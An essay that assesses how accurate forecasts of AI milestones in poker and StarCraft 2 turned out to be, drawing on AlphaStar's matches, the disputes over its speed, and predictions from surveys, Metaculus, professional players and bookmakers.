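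| What counts as meeting the milestone | When | Against June 2019 | Against January 2020 | Against mid-2021 | Median probability by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating professionals at two-player hold'em (DeepStack) | December 2016 | 2.5 years early | 3.1 years early | 4.5 years early | Under 10% |
| Beating two-player specialists (Libratus) | January 2017 | 2.4 years early | 3 years early | 4.4 years early | Under 10% |
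| Six-player success being feasible | July 2018 at the latest | At least 11 months early | At least 1.5 years early | At least 3 years early | 32% or less |
| Six-player success in public (Pluribus) | July 2019 | 1 month late | 6 months early | 2 years early | 52% |
| Public success against professionals in full-table tournaments | Apparently not by December 2026 | At least 7.5 years late | At least 6.9 years late | At least 5.5 years late | Over 90% |

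Alexander and Zhang et al. graded the forecast by the Pluribus row, but the row above it fits the survey's wording better. By that row, the researchers' forecast was at least 11 months too late, and three years or more too late if mid-2021 is the right summary of their answers.

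## Has AI met the StarCraft forecast?

No AI program seems to have met the StarCraft description, which requires beating the best human players at least half the time from a video of the screen. DeepMind's AlphaStar came closest. In December 2018, two and a half years before the median 50% date, it beat a strong professional 5–0. But it received data from the game's software instead of a picture, and it never showed that it could consistently beat the very best players. By December 2026, even the median 90% date had passed. Whether the forecast looks too early, too late or impossible to judge depends on how strictly one applies the description.

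### The matches against TLO and MaNa

AlphaStar won all five games against Dario Wünsch, a professional known as TLO, on 12 December 2018. The win is weaker evidence than a 5–0 score would normally be, because TLO had to play outside his speciality. StarCraft 2 has three "races", or factions with different units, and most professionals specialise in one. TLO specialises in Zerg, but AlphaStar could play only as and against Protoss, so he had to play Protoss too. According to Synced (2019), he prepared with about a hundred games and rated his resulting play "not pro level", though still in the top percentile of all players.

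A week later, AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, by the same score. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), places MaNa among the ten strongest Protoss players. A player has a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of winning all five games against an equal opponent, so AlphaStar was probably the stronger player under the conditions of that match.

The conditions were narrow. All the games took place on one map, and the two professionals faced a different version of the program in each game, so a player who spotted a weakness in one game could not rely on finding it in the next. Korzekwa counts 11 versions, including the one used in a later live game.

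The way the program learned made weaknesses likely. It first imitated recorded human games, then improved by playing against other versions of itself in what DeepMind calls a league. StarCraft strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that practises only against its latest version may forget how to beat an older one. The league kept old versions as opponents to prevent this. But a program trained this way learns to answer only the tactics that other versions have tried, and a human may think of others.

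MaNa beat AlphaStar on 24 January 2019, during the live broadcast in which DeepMind revealed the December results. In December, AlphaStar could see the whole map at once, except for what the fog of war hides. For the broadcast, DeepMind supplied a new version that had to move the game's camera around, as people do. MaNa won by repeatedly harassing it in a way that it never handled sensibly. Newcomb (2019), in *Have Hope, Humanity*, summed up the contest as one human win in 11 games.

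The new version had trained for only seven days. Korzekwa mainly blames the short training and the camera, and notes that versions with equally little training lost 94% of their games against the versions that beat MaNa in December. But those stronger versions may have had the same flaw. MaNa played each of them only once, so nobody knows how they would have done in a longer match.

### How much did speed matter?

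Many StarCraft players complained that AlphaStar had won by acting faster than any human could. DeepMind's figures seemed to show the opposite, as the program averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was high partly because of rapid-fire hotkeys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

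Korzekwa examined recordings of the players' fastest bursts. In AlphaStar's second game against MaNa, MaNa peaked at 615 APM over five seconds and AlphaStar at 495. MaNa's burst came early in the game, when he mostly switched back and forth between the workers and the main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar's came in the battle that probably decided the game, and most of its commands were precisely timed orders to units in the fight.

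Korzekwa then measured speed in combat, using the five December games against MaNa and 15 recordings of matches between professionals. The professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 APM in combat. A few peaks were higher, but Korzekwa could not confirm that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 without repeated clicks or commands unrelated to the battle. AlphaStar peaked at nearly 500 APM or higher in every game it won against MaNa, and on six occasions it averaged over 500 for more than five seconds.

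At 500 APM, a player gives about 42 commands in five seconds. A professional at 200 to 350 APM gives between 17 and 29, and some of those will be misplaced clicks. DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, but Korzekwa thinks it probably won through speed. His measurements are rough because he judged by eye which moments were combat and the software misplaced some events by a few seconds, but these errors seem too small to explain the gap in speed.

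This dispute matters less for the forecast than for whether AI can out-think a StarCraft professional, because the survey question doesn't limit how fast the program can act. A program that read the screen and beat the best players by issuing 10,000 commands a minute would meet the description, although some respondents may have assumed a contest at human speed.

### The Grandmaster result

DeepMind responded to the criticism with a version that could play all three races, had to use the camera and had a tighter speed limit. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues published the results on 30 October 2019 in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The program could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. DeepMind's October post, *AlphaStar* (2019), which shares its main title with the January announcement, explains that each action can count as up to three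 on the game's own counter. The limit allows up to 66 counted actions in five seconds, or 792 APM, which is well above human combat speed.

In practice the program was slower than that, averaging between 200 and 259 APM, depending on the race. Its human comparison group averaged between 234 and 317. Korzekwa looked at recordings from players who believed they had met AlphaStar online and found no peak above 380 APM, and the highest peaks came outside combat. TLO, by then a co-author of the paper, said the program's control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman.

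DeepMind tested this version on the game's European server, which matches players with opponents of similar strength. AlphaStar played anonymously against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that the final version won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking players. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players.

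That percentage still allows for about 180 better players, which is 0.2% of the roughly 90,000 ranked on the server. It also excludes most of the Korean professionals, who won every world championship until 2018.

The ratings allow a more direct comparison with the 50% in the survey question. Vinyals and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a player with rating *r* beats an opponent with rating *s*:

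P(win) ≈ Φ((r − s) / 568),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50% when the ratings are equal. AlphaStar's rating was 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. TLO's was about 6,335. AlphaStar's chance of beating TLO with its best race was therefore

Φ((6,275 − 6,335) / 568) = Φ(−0.11) ≈ 46%.

With Terran it was 31%, and with Zerg 19%. TLO ranked below MaNa, and the best players in the world were stronger than either. Against someone rated 7,000, AlphaStar would have won about 10% of its games as Protoss. Each rating rests on a limited number of games, so the 46% for Protoss could easily be a little over half, but the 10% is too low for that uncertainty to lift it above half.

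A long match might have gone worse than the ratings imply. Opponents did not know whom they were playing and rarely had a chance to study the program. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure how well it would resist exploitation in repeated games. The program also played on only four of the seven maps in use, because Blizzard had changed the selection shortly before the test and the team did not retrain it.

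David Churchill, a computer scientist who reviewed the AlphaStar paper before publication, thought people would adapt to new maps much more quickly than AlphaStar. He compared the professionals it had beaten to "benchwarmers in the NBA" in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II*. DeepMind nevertheless considered the StarCraft challenge complete.

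### The games against Serral

The best evidence that AlphaStar could beat a top player comes from informal games at a fan convention. At BlizzCon in Anaheim on 1 and 2 November 2019, Blizzard set up computers for visitors to play AlphaStar. Mamiit (2019), in *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II*, reports that the camera view and the limit of 22 actions applied there too. One player was Joona Sotala, known as Serral, the 2018 world champion.

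Accounts of the score differ. According to a game-by-game description posted online, AlphaStar won four games, three as Protoss and one as Zerg, and lost one as Terran. Levermore later put its record at two wins in three games, with heavy restrictions on Serral. The game-by-game description is probably more reliable because it is more specific, but neither account is official.

Even the better score is weak evidence. If two players are equally good, a given player will win at least four of five games about 19% of the time (6 in 32). Serral reportedly played without warming up and without the usual equipment, a serious handicap in a game that demands hundreds of commands a minute. Levermore may have had these restrictions in mind. Two of AlphaStar's wins were very narrow. In the game it lost, it kept building units suited to stopping an early attack long after Serral had moved on to a stronger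 army.

Another player at the same event, also without a warm-up or personal equipment, reportedly beat AlphaStar by seven games to three and had largely worked out how it played by the end. I think those ten games are a better guide than Serral's five to how a long match against a well-prepared champion would have gone. But AlphaStar won four games against Serral, and even under these conditions, that means it cannot have been far below the top players.

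### What AlphaStar could see

None of these results meets the video condition. AlphaStar received a simplified map and a list of up to 512 units and other objects, with the type, position, health and other properties of each.

Even with the camera, AlphaStar received a list of units rather than video. The camera restricted what it could learn about enemy units outside the view, but it still received the owner and exact position of any that its own units could see. The list also included things that a human player has to infer or remember, such as an enemy's armour upgrades and the time until a unit can attack again. Some reports described the October version as seeing what a human would see, which is roughly true of the area it covered, but it received the information in a different form.

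The table compares each result with the three conditions in the question.

| Result | Against the best players? | Won at least half? | From a video of the screen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLO and MaNa, December 2018 | MaNa was close, TLO was playing an unfamiliar race | Yes, 10 of 10 | No |
| MaNa, January 2019 | Close | No, 0 of 1 | No |
| European server, 2019 | Mostly not | Yes, 61 of 90 | No |
| Serral, November 2019 | Yes, but without normal preparation | Yes, reportedly 4 of 5 | No |

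### Why the judges disagreed

Korzekwa wrote in September 2019 that the prediction "has not yet resolved", because the video condition had not been met. Judging from conversations with machine learning experts, Korzekwa added that reading the screen did not seem out of reach, so an even chance by 2021 still looked reasonable. Katja Grace similarly wrote in *Atari early*, in April 2020, that AI seemed close on StarCraft, though as far as she knew nobody had resolved the prediction exactly as stated.

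Levermore initially answered yes in 2023, reading "the best human players" broadly as professionals in general, whom AlphaStar had beaten more than half the time. Scott Alexander objected that AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players but not the champions, and that he had seen no further progress since 2019. Levermore agreed that the phrase should probably mean the very best and changed the answer to no. The video condition would have ruled out AlphaStar on either reading.

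Levermore did discuss that condition for a different milestone. He took it to mean that a program may train on any data but must rely on the video alone while playing. This reading seems right, and it makes the task considerably easier, because the game's software can produce a picture and the matching list of units together. A lab could therefore generate as many labelled examples as it needed to teach a program to read the screen.

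A commenter replied that either verdict was reasonable. The commenter argued that DeepMind had slowed AlphaStar down because winning through speed is boring, and that a program without those limits should be able to beat the best players. A lab could also train an image classifier to turn the picture into the list that AlphaStar needed. If so, the task was already feasible in the survey's sense, whether or not anyone did it.

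### Was the task feasible anyway?

Reading the screen is probably the easier half of the commenter's proposal. It would still weaken a program's play somewhat, because the program would have to spend actions looking around and remember what it can no longer see. Vinyals and colleagues measured part of this effect in versions of their program trained only to imitate people. Versions that had to use the game's camera won 87% of their games against the strong built-in "Elite" opponent, compared with 96% for those that didn't. Mistakes in recognising units would lower the win rate further.

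The case for removing the speed limits is less clear. In its favour, AlphaStar beat MaNa 5–0 under the loose limits of December 2018, whereas a later version under tight limits was rated below TLO. But the later version also had to learn three races and several maps, and it used the camera.

Vinyals and colleagues also tested the effect of the speed limit by training otherwise similar programs with different limits. Lowering the limit far enough made the programs much weaker. Raising it above the standard level also made them weaker, which the researchers did not expect. They suggest that the faster programs may have spent their training refining control of individual units instead of learning varied strategies.

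This is weak evidence against the idea that a lab could simply switch off the limit. The programs in the test trained for a short time, on one map and with one race, and the researchers rated them against other programs. Extra speed should help more against people, who cannot match a computer's fast unit control as another program can.

Speed also does not fix AlphaStar's other faults. Players who studied its games found that it scouted poorly, placed buildings badly and was slow to change a failing plan. Korzekwa describes games in which it appeared to trap its own units behind its buildings. A fast enough program might win before these faults mattered, though I would not count on that against a champion who had weeks to practise.

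Alexander said a year of concerted effort might have been enough but called the idea speculative, which seems fair given where things stood in 2019 and 2020. DeepMind had taken about two years from announcing the project to beat MaNa, and ten more months to reach Grandmaster level under the new limits. Another year might have produced a champion-level AI that could read the screen, or only a slightly better Grandmaster-level one.

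The task looks much easier in 2026. Vinyals and colleagues trained 12 programs for 44 days on a total of 384 of Google's AI chips, a tiny fraction of what a leading lab has now. The finished program ran on a single consumer graphics card. The team published its methods in detail, so a lab could build on them. It could make the program read the screen, loosen the limit on how fast it acts, train it for much longer and hire professionals to look for weaknesses. I think a well-resourced lab that did this would probably succeed within a year, which would make the task feasible by the survey's definition.

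It is much harder to say when the task became feasible. No program seems to have won a long match against the world's best players between 2020 and December 2026, and none seems to have played at professional level from a video of the screen. But DeepMind is no longer pursuing the game, so the lack of such a result is weak evidence about whether a lab could have produced one.

### How far off was the forecast?

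AlphaStar beat MaNa 2.5 years after the survey. Interpolating between the median 10% and 50% dates, as for poker, gives the probability for that date:

10% + (50% − 10%) × (2.5 − 2) / (5 − 2) ≈ 17%.

The same calculation gives 29% for late October 2019. AlphaStar had beaten a strong professional by December 2018. If that is enough, the definition of "feasible" moves the date back at least a year, to December 2017 at the latest, when the median probability was still below 10%.

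The table gives the error under each reading, measured from both the median 50% date of June 2021 and the survey paper's combined estimate of June 2022.

| What counts as meeting the milestone | When | Against June 2021 | Against June 2022 | Median probability by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating a strong professional being feasible | December 2017 at the latest | At least 3.5 years early | At least 4.5 years early | Under 10% |
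| Beating a strong professional in a match (MaNa) | December 2018 | 2.5 years early | 3.5 years early | 17% |
| Grandmaster level with camera and speed limits | October 2019 | 1.7 years early | 2.7 years early | 29% |
| Winning informal games against a recent world champion (Serral) | November 2019 | 1.6 years early | 2.6 years early | 29% |
| The full task being feasible | Unknown, probably by December 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
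| The full task done in public | Apparently not by December 2026 | At least 5.5 years late | At least 4.5 years late | Over 90% |

The survey asked when the full task would be feasible, which is the only reading that nobody can date. If a lab could have built such a program by 2021, the median forecast was about right or even too late. If it became possible only around 2025, the forecast was about four years too early. Graders who want a definite answer have to use the last row instead, as Levermore did by counting only what labs had publicly shown. This method treats a task that nobody attempted the same as one that proved too hard.

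The median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group gave AI a 90% chance of succeeding at StarCraft by June 2026, but that date passed without a public success. The fixed-years group had been less confident about the same date, so a failure would have surprised them much less.

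## What did other forecasters predict?

Bloggers, StarCraft professionals, bookmakers and users of a forecasting website also made predictions about the two games. Before January 2019, most people who predicted when a program would beat a StarCraft professional thought it would take longer than it did. After AlphaStar beat one, several people predicted that a program would soon beat the very best players, but it did not happen as soon as they expected. The clearest forecast for poker was the betting odds before the Libratus match, which made the program a clear underdog.

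### Brundage's even odds on StarCraft

On 4 January 2017, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, published a list of short-term AI forecasts, including a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. Brundage did not say what kind of match would count, and admitted choosing the forecast partly because it was more interesting than some of the others.

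AlphaStar beat TLO and MaNa in December 2018, so the event Brundage forecast happened less than three weeks before the deadline. The 2016 survey medians imply a probability of only about 17% by then. This doesn't show that Brundage was the better forecaster, because the survey asked about beating the best players from a video of the screen, while Brundage's forecast counted a win against any professional.

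DeepMind kept the matches secret until 24 January 2019. Anyone who graded the forecast at New Year would have recorded that the event had not happened, then had to correct this a few weeks later. Brundage's 50% scores the same either way, but a forecast of 80% would have gone from a bad Brier score to a very good one after the correction.

The obvious remedy is to wait before grading the forecasts, though nobody can know how long is enough. Waiting is also more likely to reveal secret wins than secret losses, because labs usually want to announce a win but can keep quiet about a loss and try again.

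Brundage had a bet on this forecast. Nintil's *A list of all my bets*, a page on a personal blog, records a $100 bet against him that no bot would beat StarCraft professionals in 2018. The two sides delayed the decision until 15 May 2019 in case a 2018 result was initially kept secret.

That precaution worked, but Nintil still lists the bet as "Unclear" because AlphaStar may have won through faster input and the bet implicitly assumed a fair match. Nintil's list has entries as recent as December 2025, so the two sides probably never settled the bet.

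Brundage won under the recorded wording, which contains no speed limit. Nintil's objection is still reasonable if both sides had a fair contest in mind, because Korzekwa's analysis suggests that speed probably decided the games.

Brundage made a second StarCraft forecast on the same day, giving a 60% chance that at least one of the top three programs in the 2017 edition of an annual StarCraft bot contest would use deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks). The best deep-learning program came fourth. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), Brundage marked the forecast false, but noted that deep learning had made progress on parts of the game and that a looser reading could have made the forecast true.

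The forecast may have been only a year early. MIT Technology Review reported that a hand-coded bot won the 2018 contest, but the teams in second and third place used more modern machine learning.

Brundage's forecasts for 2017 had an average Brier score of 0.22, and all the errors came from expecting too much progress. That figure mistakenly includes a sub-prediction that Brundage had decided not to count. Without it, the average is 0.21. Neither figure includes the forecast about beating a professional, because it still had a year to run.

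### The Metaculus forecast

On Metaculus, a website that collects and combines its users' forecasts, 258 people answered a question about StarCraft 2, *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional*. Their combined forecast had a median of 8 August 2019, with a 25% chance of a date before 29 January 2019 and a 25% chance of one after 29 July 2020.

Metaculus resolved the question as 24 January 2019, the day of the announcement. That was six and a half months before the median and just outside the middle half of the forecast. Measured from the MaNa match instead, the median was nearly eight months late.

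Metaculus's error of eight months is small compared with those of the StarCraft specialists below, but the comparison favors Metaculus because its users can revise their forecasts while a question is open. The combined forecast may therefore largely reflect what people thought in late 2018, when they had known for two years that DeepMind was working on the game.

The word "impressive" could have made the Metaculus question as hard to settle as Brundage's bet, which had an unstated fairness condition. Metaculus evidently decided that ten straight wins were impressive enough, whatever the program's speed. The same matches settled the Metaculus question, left Brundage's bet unclear and did not meet the 2016 survey's description.

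### What specialists and players expected before 2019

StarCraft players made predictions before the 2016 survey. In March 2016, while AlphaGo was beating Lee Sedol, the retired professional Lim Yo-hwan (BoxeR) said it would be a mistake to think that AI could beat humans at StarCraft. Kotaku Australia reported the remark and contrasted it with the milder doubts of another retired champion, Lee Young-ho (Flash).

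A year later, in spring 2017, MIT Technology Review asked two leading players how they would do against a program like AlphaGo. Byun Hyun Woo, who was 24 and the 2016 StarCraft 2 world champion, did not think AI could beat a professional, "at least not in my lifetime". He argued that such programs reacted badly to unexpected situations and that it was hard to build one that was good at both short-term and long-term decisions. He planned to beat them with unconventional tactics.

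Lee Jaedong, a recently retired professional, thought a program could win because it would never tire and could act much faster than a person, but he gave no date.

Byun's forecast proved wrong within two years, but his reasoning holds up better. MaNa won the live game in January 2019 with harassment close to what Byun had proposed. Lee was right about the outcome and probably about the reason.

Reporters consulted David Churchill more often than any other specialist. He ran the annual bot contest and later reviewed the AlphaStar paper. In the same article, Churchill estimated that a program would trounce a professional like Byun or Lee in five to ten years. In August 2017 he guessed that it would take five years for a bot to be able to beat a human, according to WIRED's *Google DeepMind AI Declares Galactic War on StarCraft* (2017). Both times he warned that experts had given similar estimates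 for Go just before AlphaGo appeared.

Churchill's estimates look more than three years too late if MaNa's defeat counts. But Byun was a world champion, and as of December 2026 no program seems to have beaten a player of that standard in a properly organised match. If the first estimate meant players as good as Byun, its range of 2022 to 2027 has not quite ended.

Another professional, Song Byung-gu, played four bots at Sejong University in Seoul on 31 October 2017. He beat all four in a total of 27 minutes, although the bots had no speed limit (Tyson 2017, *Humans still reign supreme in StarCraft gaming*). Song still said that humans might start losing in less than three to four years if Google, Facebook and other large companies put more people on the problem, according to The Korea Times.

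AlphaStar beat TLO just over 13 months later. Song had said only that humans "may" lose, which is hard to prove wrong, but he had identified the most important factor. The bots he had beaten came from a poorly funded field, and their skill was a poor indication of what a large laboratory could achieve.

Churchill's experience was mostly with that same field. After the autumn 2018 contest, he told MIT Technology Review that bots were nowhere near expert level: "We aren't even close." He was accurately describing contest bots rather than making a forecast. Even Facebook's entry, which came second, was far from professional standard. But within weeks, DeepMind had a program that could beat professionals, which hardly anyone outside the company knew.

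Oriol Vinyals, who led DeepMind's StarCraft work, was cautious too. In *Checking in with the DeepMind StarCraft II Team*, an interview published on 4 March 2018, Groot (2018) asked him whether the program would end up better than any human. Vinyals said he could not predict whether it would beat the very best players. He thought the approach would scale well, but he described basic difficulties. An untrained program would move the camera away from its base and rarely find its way back, or select all its workers and send them off somewhere.

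On 3 November 2018, Vinyals showed that the program had learned to beat the game's hardest built-in opponent. When someone asked whether people could play against it that day, he said it was "still a bit early in the research", according to Korzekwa. The program beat TLO 39 days later.

His remarks don't count as failed forecasts. In March he declined to make a forecast, and he was right to be unsure about the best players. In November he was answering a question about that day. A company also has little to gain from promising a win it may not get. Still, even the person best placed to know was not publicly predicting a win over professionals a few weeks before it happened.

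The table compares the predictions with AlphaStar's wins in December 2018, on the loose reading that beating any professional is enough.

| Made | Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | BoxeR | AI will not beat humans | Wrong after 2.8 years |
| January 2017 | Brundage | 50% by the end of 2018 | Happened in time |
| Spring 2017 | Byun | Not in his lifetime | Wrong in under two years |
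| Spring 2017 | Churchill | Five to ten years | More than three years too late |
| August 2017 | Churchill | Five years | 3.7 years too late |
| Autumn 2017 | Song | Possibly in under three to four years, if large companies invest | Happened in just over a year |
| By January 2019 | Metaculus users | Median of August 2019 | Nearly eight months too late |

### What people remembered expecting

Some people described their expectations only after they knew the result. These statements are weaker evidence than dated predictions because people tend to remember their expectations as closer to what happened, and nobody can check those memories.

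Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, told The Verge in January 2019 that AlphaStar's victory had only been "a matter of time". He also thought the program was brittle, failing when a human pushed it into unfamiliar situations. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, was more surprised by the Grandmaster result that October. He told Scientific American that he had not expected such play so quickly, "maybe not for another couple of years".

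In January and February 2019, Korzekwa sent an informal questionnaire to a larger group made up of his Facebook friends, his colleagues at AI Impacts and members of an effective altruism group. He received 22 replies and discarded two that failed a check for careless answers. The remaining 20 people were interested acquaintances, with a few experts among them. On average, they rated their expertise at 4.6 out of 10 for StarCraft 2 and 4.9 for AI.

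Eight of the 20 said they had expected AlphaStar's level of play around that time. Seven had expected it later, one had expected it earlier, and four had no expectation. Korzekwa also asked how many years off they had been. Weighted by expertise, the average expectation was nine months after the announcement.

This group may have remembered fairly accurately. Nine months after the announcement is October 2019, only two months later than the median forecast Metaculus users made before they knew the result. The agreement could be a coincidence in such a small sample. Korzekwa also suggests that some respondents had already brought their forecasts forward in 2016, when they learned that DeepMind was working on the game. If so, their answers are weak evidence of what they would have predicted at the time of the survey.

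### What people predicted next

The same questionnaire asked about the future, and those answers did much worse. Korzekwa asked how many years it would be until the public saw a program that received only screen pixels, acted and reacted at human speed, and was "very clearly better than the best humans". The median answer was two years, or early 2021. The average weighted by expertise was a little under four years, because two people expected it to take much longer.

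No program seems to have done this by December 2026, so the median was too early by almost six years or more. The task was harder than the one in the 2016 survey, which had no speed limit and required winning only half the time. Yet the median date was a few months earlier than the survey's June 2021. AlphaStar's wins may have led people to forecast earlier dates, or Korzekwa's acquaintances may have been more optimistic about AI than the researchers in the survey.

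Korzekwa warns that he did not word the questions carefully enough to support strong conclusions. The wording required the program to appear in public, so the forecast depended on some laboratory continuing to work on StarCraft, and DeepMind stopped within the year. The respondents may have misjudged DeepMind's interest in the game as much as the difficulty of the task.

Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher, made a similar mistake and published a review of it. In February 2019 he predicted that if DeepMind restricted only the camera, AlphaStar would be able to beat any professional in a best-of-five series within a year, with any race and on any map. He put the chance at somewhat over 50% if DeepMind also limited the program's speed.

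DeepMind did limit the speed, so only the second forecast applies. In *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, Irpan (2019) recalls that his forecast had been about 55% and lowers it to 45%, with three months left. DeepMind never showed the predicted result, so the original forecast has a Brier score of 0.55² ≈ 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

Irpan's other, bolder prediction came in July 2019, when DeepMind announced that AlphaStar would play anonymously online. He expected it to beat everyone, but it lost about a third of its test games. Irpan explains that he took the announcement as a sign that the program was already superhuman, because DeepMind had usually announced things only when it was very confident of the result. He later thought that DeepMind might have announced the test partly for legal reasons, and that it had been confident only that the program was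 worth testing.

A second Metaculus question, from the user SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050 (2019), was when an AI would defeat one of the top ten StarCraft 2 players. It opened on 17 November 2019, two weeks after Serral's informal games against AlphaStar, and 154 people made forecasts. It closed four years later without a qualifying win, and Metaculus resolved it as later than 30 November 2023. The final community forecast was the same, but this shows no foresight because by the last day everyone could see that the date was about to pass.

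### Betting on the poker match

The best-documented poker forecast from outside the survey concerns Libratus. On 11 January 2017, the first day of the match, Carnegie Mellon's announcement, *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"* (Spice, 2017), reported that international betting sites were offering odds of between 4-to-1 and 5-to-1 against the program. Card Player's *Poker Bot Doubles Lead In Historic Match Against Top Human Players* and Darrow (2017), writing in Fortune, gave the same odds over the next few days. The three reports are probably not independent, because Card Player's wording is very close to the university's.

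At 4-to-1 against, someone who bets $1 on Libratus wins $4 if it wins and loses the dollar if it doesn't. The bet breaks even if the program's chance of winning is

1 / (4 + 1) = 20%.

Odds of 5-to-1 imply a probability of 1/6, or about 17%. Bookmakers usually offer slightly less than fair odds to make a profit, so their own estimates were probably a little lower. They may also have been adjusting the odds in response to bets from poker fans who backed the humans.

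Libratus won easily, so these odds have a Brier score of between 0.64 and 0.69. That is poor, but one match is not enough to show that the odds were unreasonable, and the humans had finished ahead in the previous match, against Claudico.

There were public reasons to expect a closer match this time. Before play began, Spice reported in *Upping the Ante* that the team had used around 15 million core hours to build Libratus, compared with two to three million for Claudico. (A core hour is one processor core running for an hour.) Libratus also had a new method for the last stages of a hand, where the professionals had found Claudico's bluffs too obvious.

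Two people involved in the match were less sure of a human win than the betting sites, though neither gave a probability. Jason Les, who had also played Claudico, expected a harder opponent this time. He told Spice that the result was hard to predict because professionals had also improved, by studying with game theory software. Craig Clark, the general manager of the casino that hosted the match, said the odds might favour the computer, but he had an interest in promoting the event.

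After the match, one of Les's teammates said that Libratus was tougher than he had expected, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. His remark is consistent with the odds, but like the StarCraft reactions, it is a recollection rather than a forecast.

When Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in July 2019, its co-creator Tuomas Sandholm told Scientific American that he had never imagined reaching this in his lifetime. If he held that view in 2016, he was far more pessimistic than the median survey respondent, who gave even odds that AI would reach the World Series of Poker milestone by June 2019. But his remark may not reflect what he expected in 2016. He made it while announcing his own success, when it is natural to stress how hard the problem had seemed, and he had been working on the problem well before then.

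## What did researchers say when asked again?

In summer 2022, researchers gave AI an even chance of meeting the poker milestone by 2027, although Pluribus had already beaten professionals in 2019, the year that respondents in 2016 had predicted. If researchers could place a past result five years in the future, the 2016 forecast may reflect less foresight than it seems to.

### The three later surveys

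Zhang and colleagues ran their survey mostly in September and October 2019 and used forecasts from 296 researchers. They left poker out because they considered it achieved. StarCraft is also missing from their milestones, and they do not say why. The survey therefore has no new forecast for either game, but the team also recontacted people who had responded in 2016 and matched 49 people's answers to see how their views had changed.

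*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025, reports the other two surveys. In 2022, 738 authors from the same two conferences as in 2016 took part. In October 2023, after the team had added three more conferences and a journal, 2,778 took part. The additions made little difference to the poker and StarCraft forecasts. In 2023, authors from the original conferences and the other respondents gave 50% dates about half a year apart for poker and even closer for StarCraft.

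Both surveys asked when tasks would be feasible, as the 2016 survey had. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), mentions minor edits to some task descriptions, but the poker sentence and the StarCraft conditions stayed the same, including that the AI would be given a video of the screen. The team kept every task from 2016, whether or not they thought AI had already done it.

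| Survey | Respondents | Answers per game | Poker, 50% date | StarCraft 2, 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 37 for poker, 24 for StarCraft | 2019 (3 years away) | 2021 (5 years away) |
| 2019 | 296, plus 49 matched from 2016 | None | Not asked | Not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | About 90 at most | 2027 (5 years away) | 2025 (3 years away) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | About 250 | 2028 or sooner | 2028 or sooner |

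The 2016 dates are the fixed-probabilities medians. The 2022 dates, also medians, come from Alexander. The figure of 90 answers is based on the assumption that each person in 2022 answered questions about four of the 32 tasks, as in 2016.

The 2023 entries are less exact because Grace and colleagues show the dates for individual tasks only in charts. One chart appears to order the tasks by the date when the combined forecast reaches 50%, with poker fifth and StarCraft thirteenth. Both come before building a website that handles payments, which the researchers expected by 2028.

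The paper also tests whether the 50% answers in the fixed-probabilities group changed between 2022 and 2023. The average predicted wait for poker, leaving out extreme answers, was about a year shorter in 2023, and the wait for StarCraft was about half a year longer. Neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.37 and 0.52).

### What moved between 2016 and 2022

Over six years, the forecast date for poker moved eight years later, a bigger shift than for any other task in Alexander's comparison. The StarCraft date moved four years later, from 2021 to 2025. Alexander gives a shift of five years because he lists the earlier date as 2020, but the 2016 median forecast was five years, which points to 2021.

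Between 2016 and 2022, the researchers' forecast for poker went from three years away to five, while their forecast for StarCraft went from five years away to three. In 2022 they therefore expected poker to take longer than StarCraft, even though a program had arguably mastered poker already and none had met the description for StarCraft.

I would not conclude much from this reversal. The 2016 medians come from only 20 answers for poker and 12 for StarCraft. With 20 answers in order, the range from the sixth to the fifteenth contains the wider population's median about 96% of the time. For poker, that range was two to five years, so the typical researcher may have thought poker was five years away in both surveys. In the 2023 chart, poker was ahead of StarCraft again.

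The comparison is also between different people. About 45 people took both surveys, according to Alexander. If the software assigned tasks at random each time, each of them had a one in eight chance of getting poker in each survey. The expected number who answered about poker twice is

45 × 1/8 × 1/8 ≈ 0.7.

The data cannot show whether individual researchers changed their minds about poker, but three years after Pluribus, researchers chosen in the same way still mostly treated the milestone as yet to be reached.

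### Do researchers name a customary distance?

Alexander suggests that respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, and that the same number sounds reasonable whenever they are asked. The idea comes from Platt's Law, a half-joking observation, named after Charles Platt, that people always expect transformative AI in about 30 years. For smaller tasks, the number would be lower. Someone might say six years for a task that sounds hard but not impossible, which means 2022 if asked in 2016 and 2028 if asked in 2022.

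Across the 32 tasks, the predicted dates moved by a median of three years between the surveys. They would not have moved if researchers had a fixed date in mind, and would have moved by six years if researchers always predicted the same number of years ahead. Alexander describes the result as about halfway between these two patterns.

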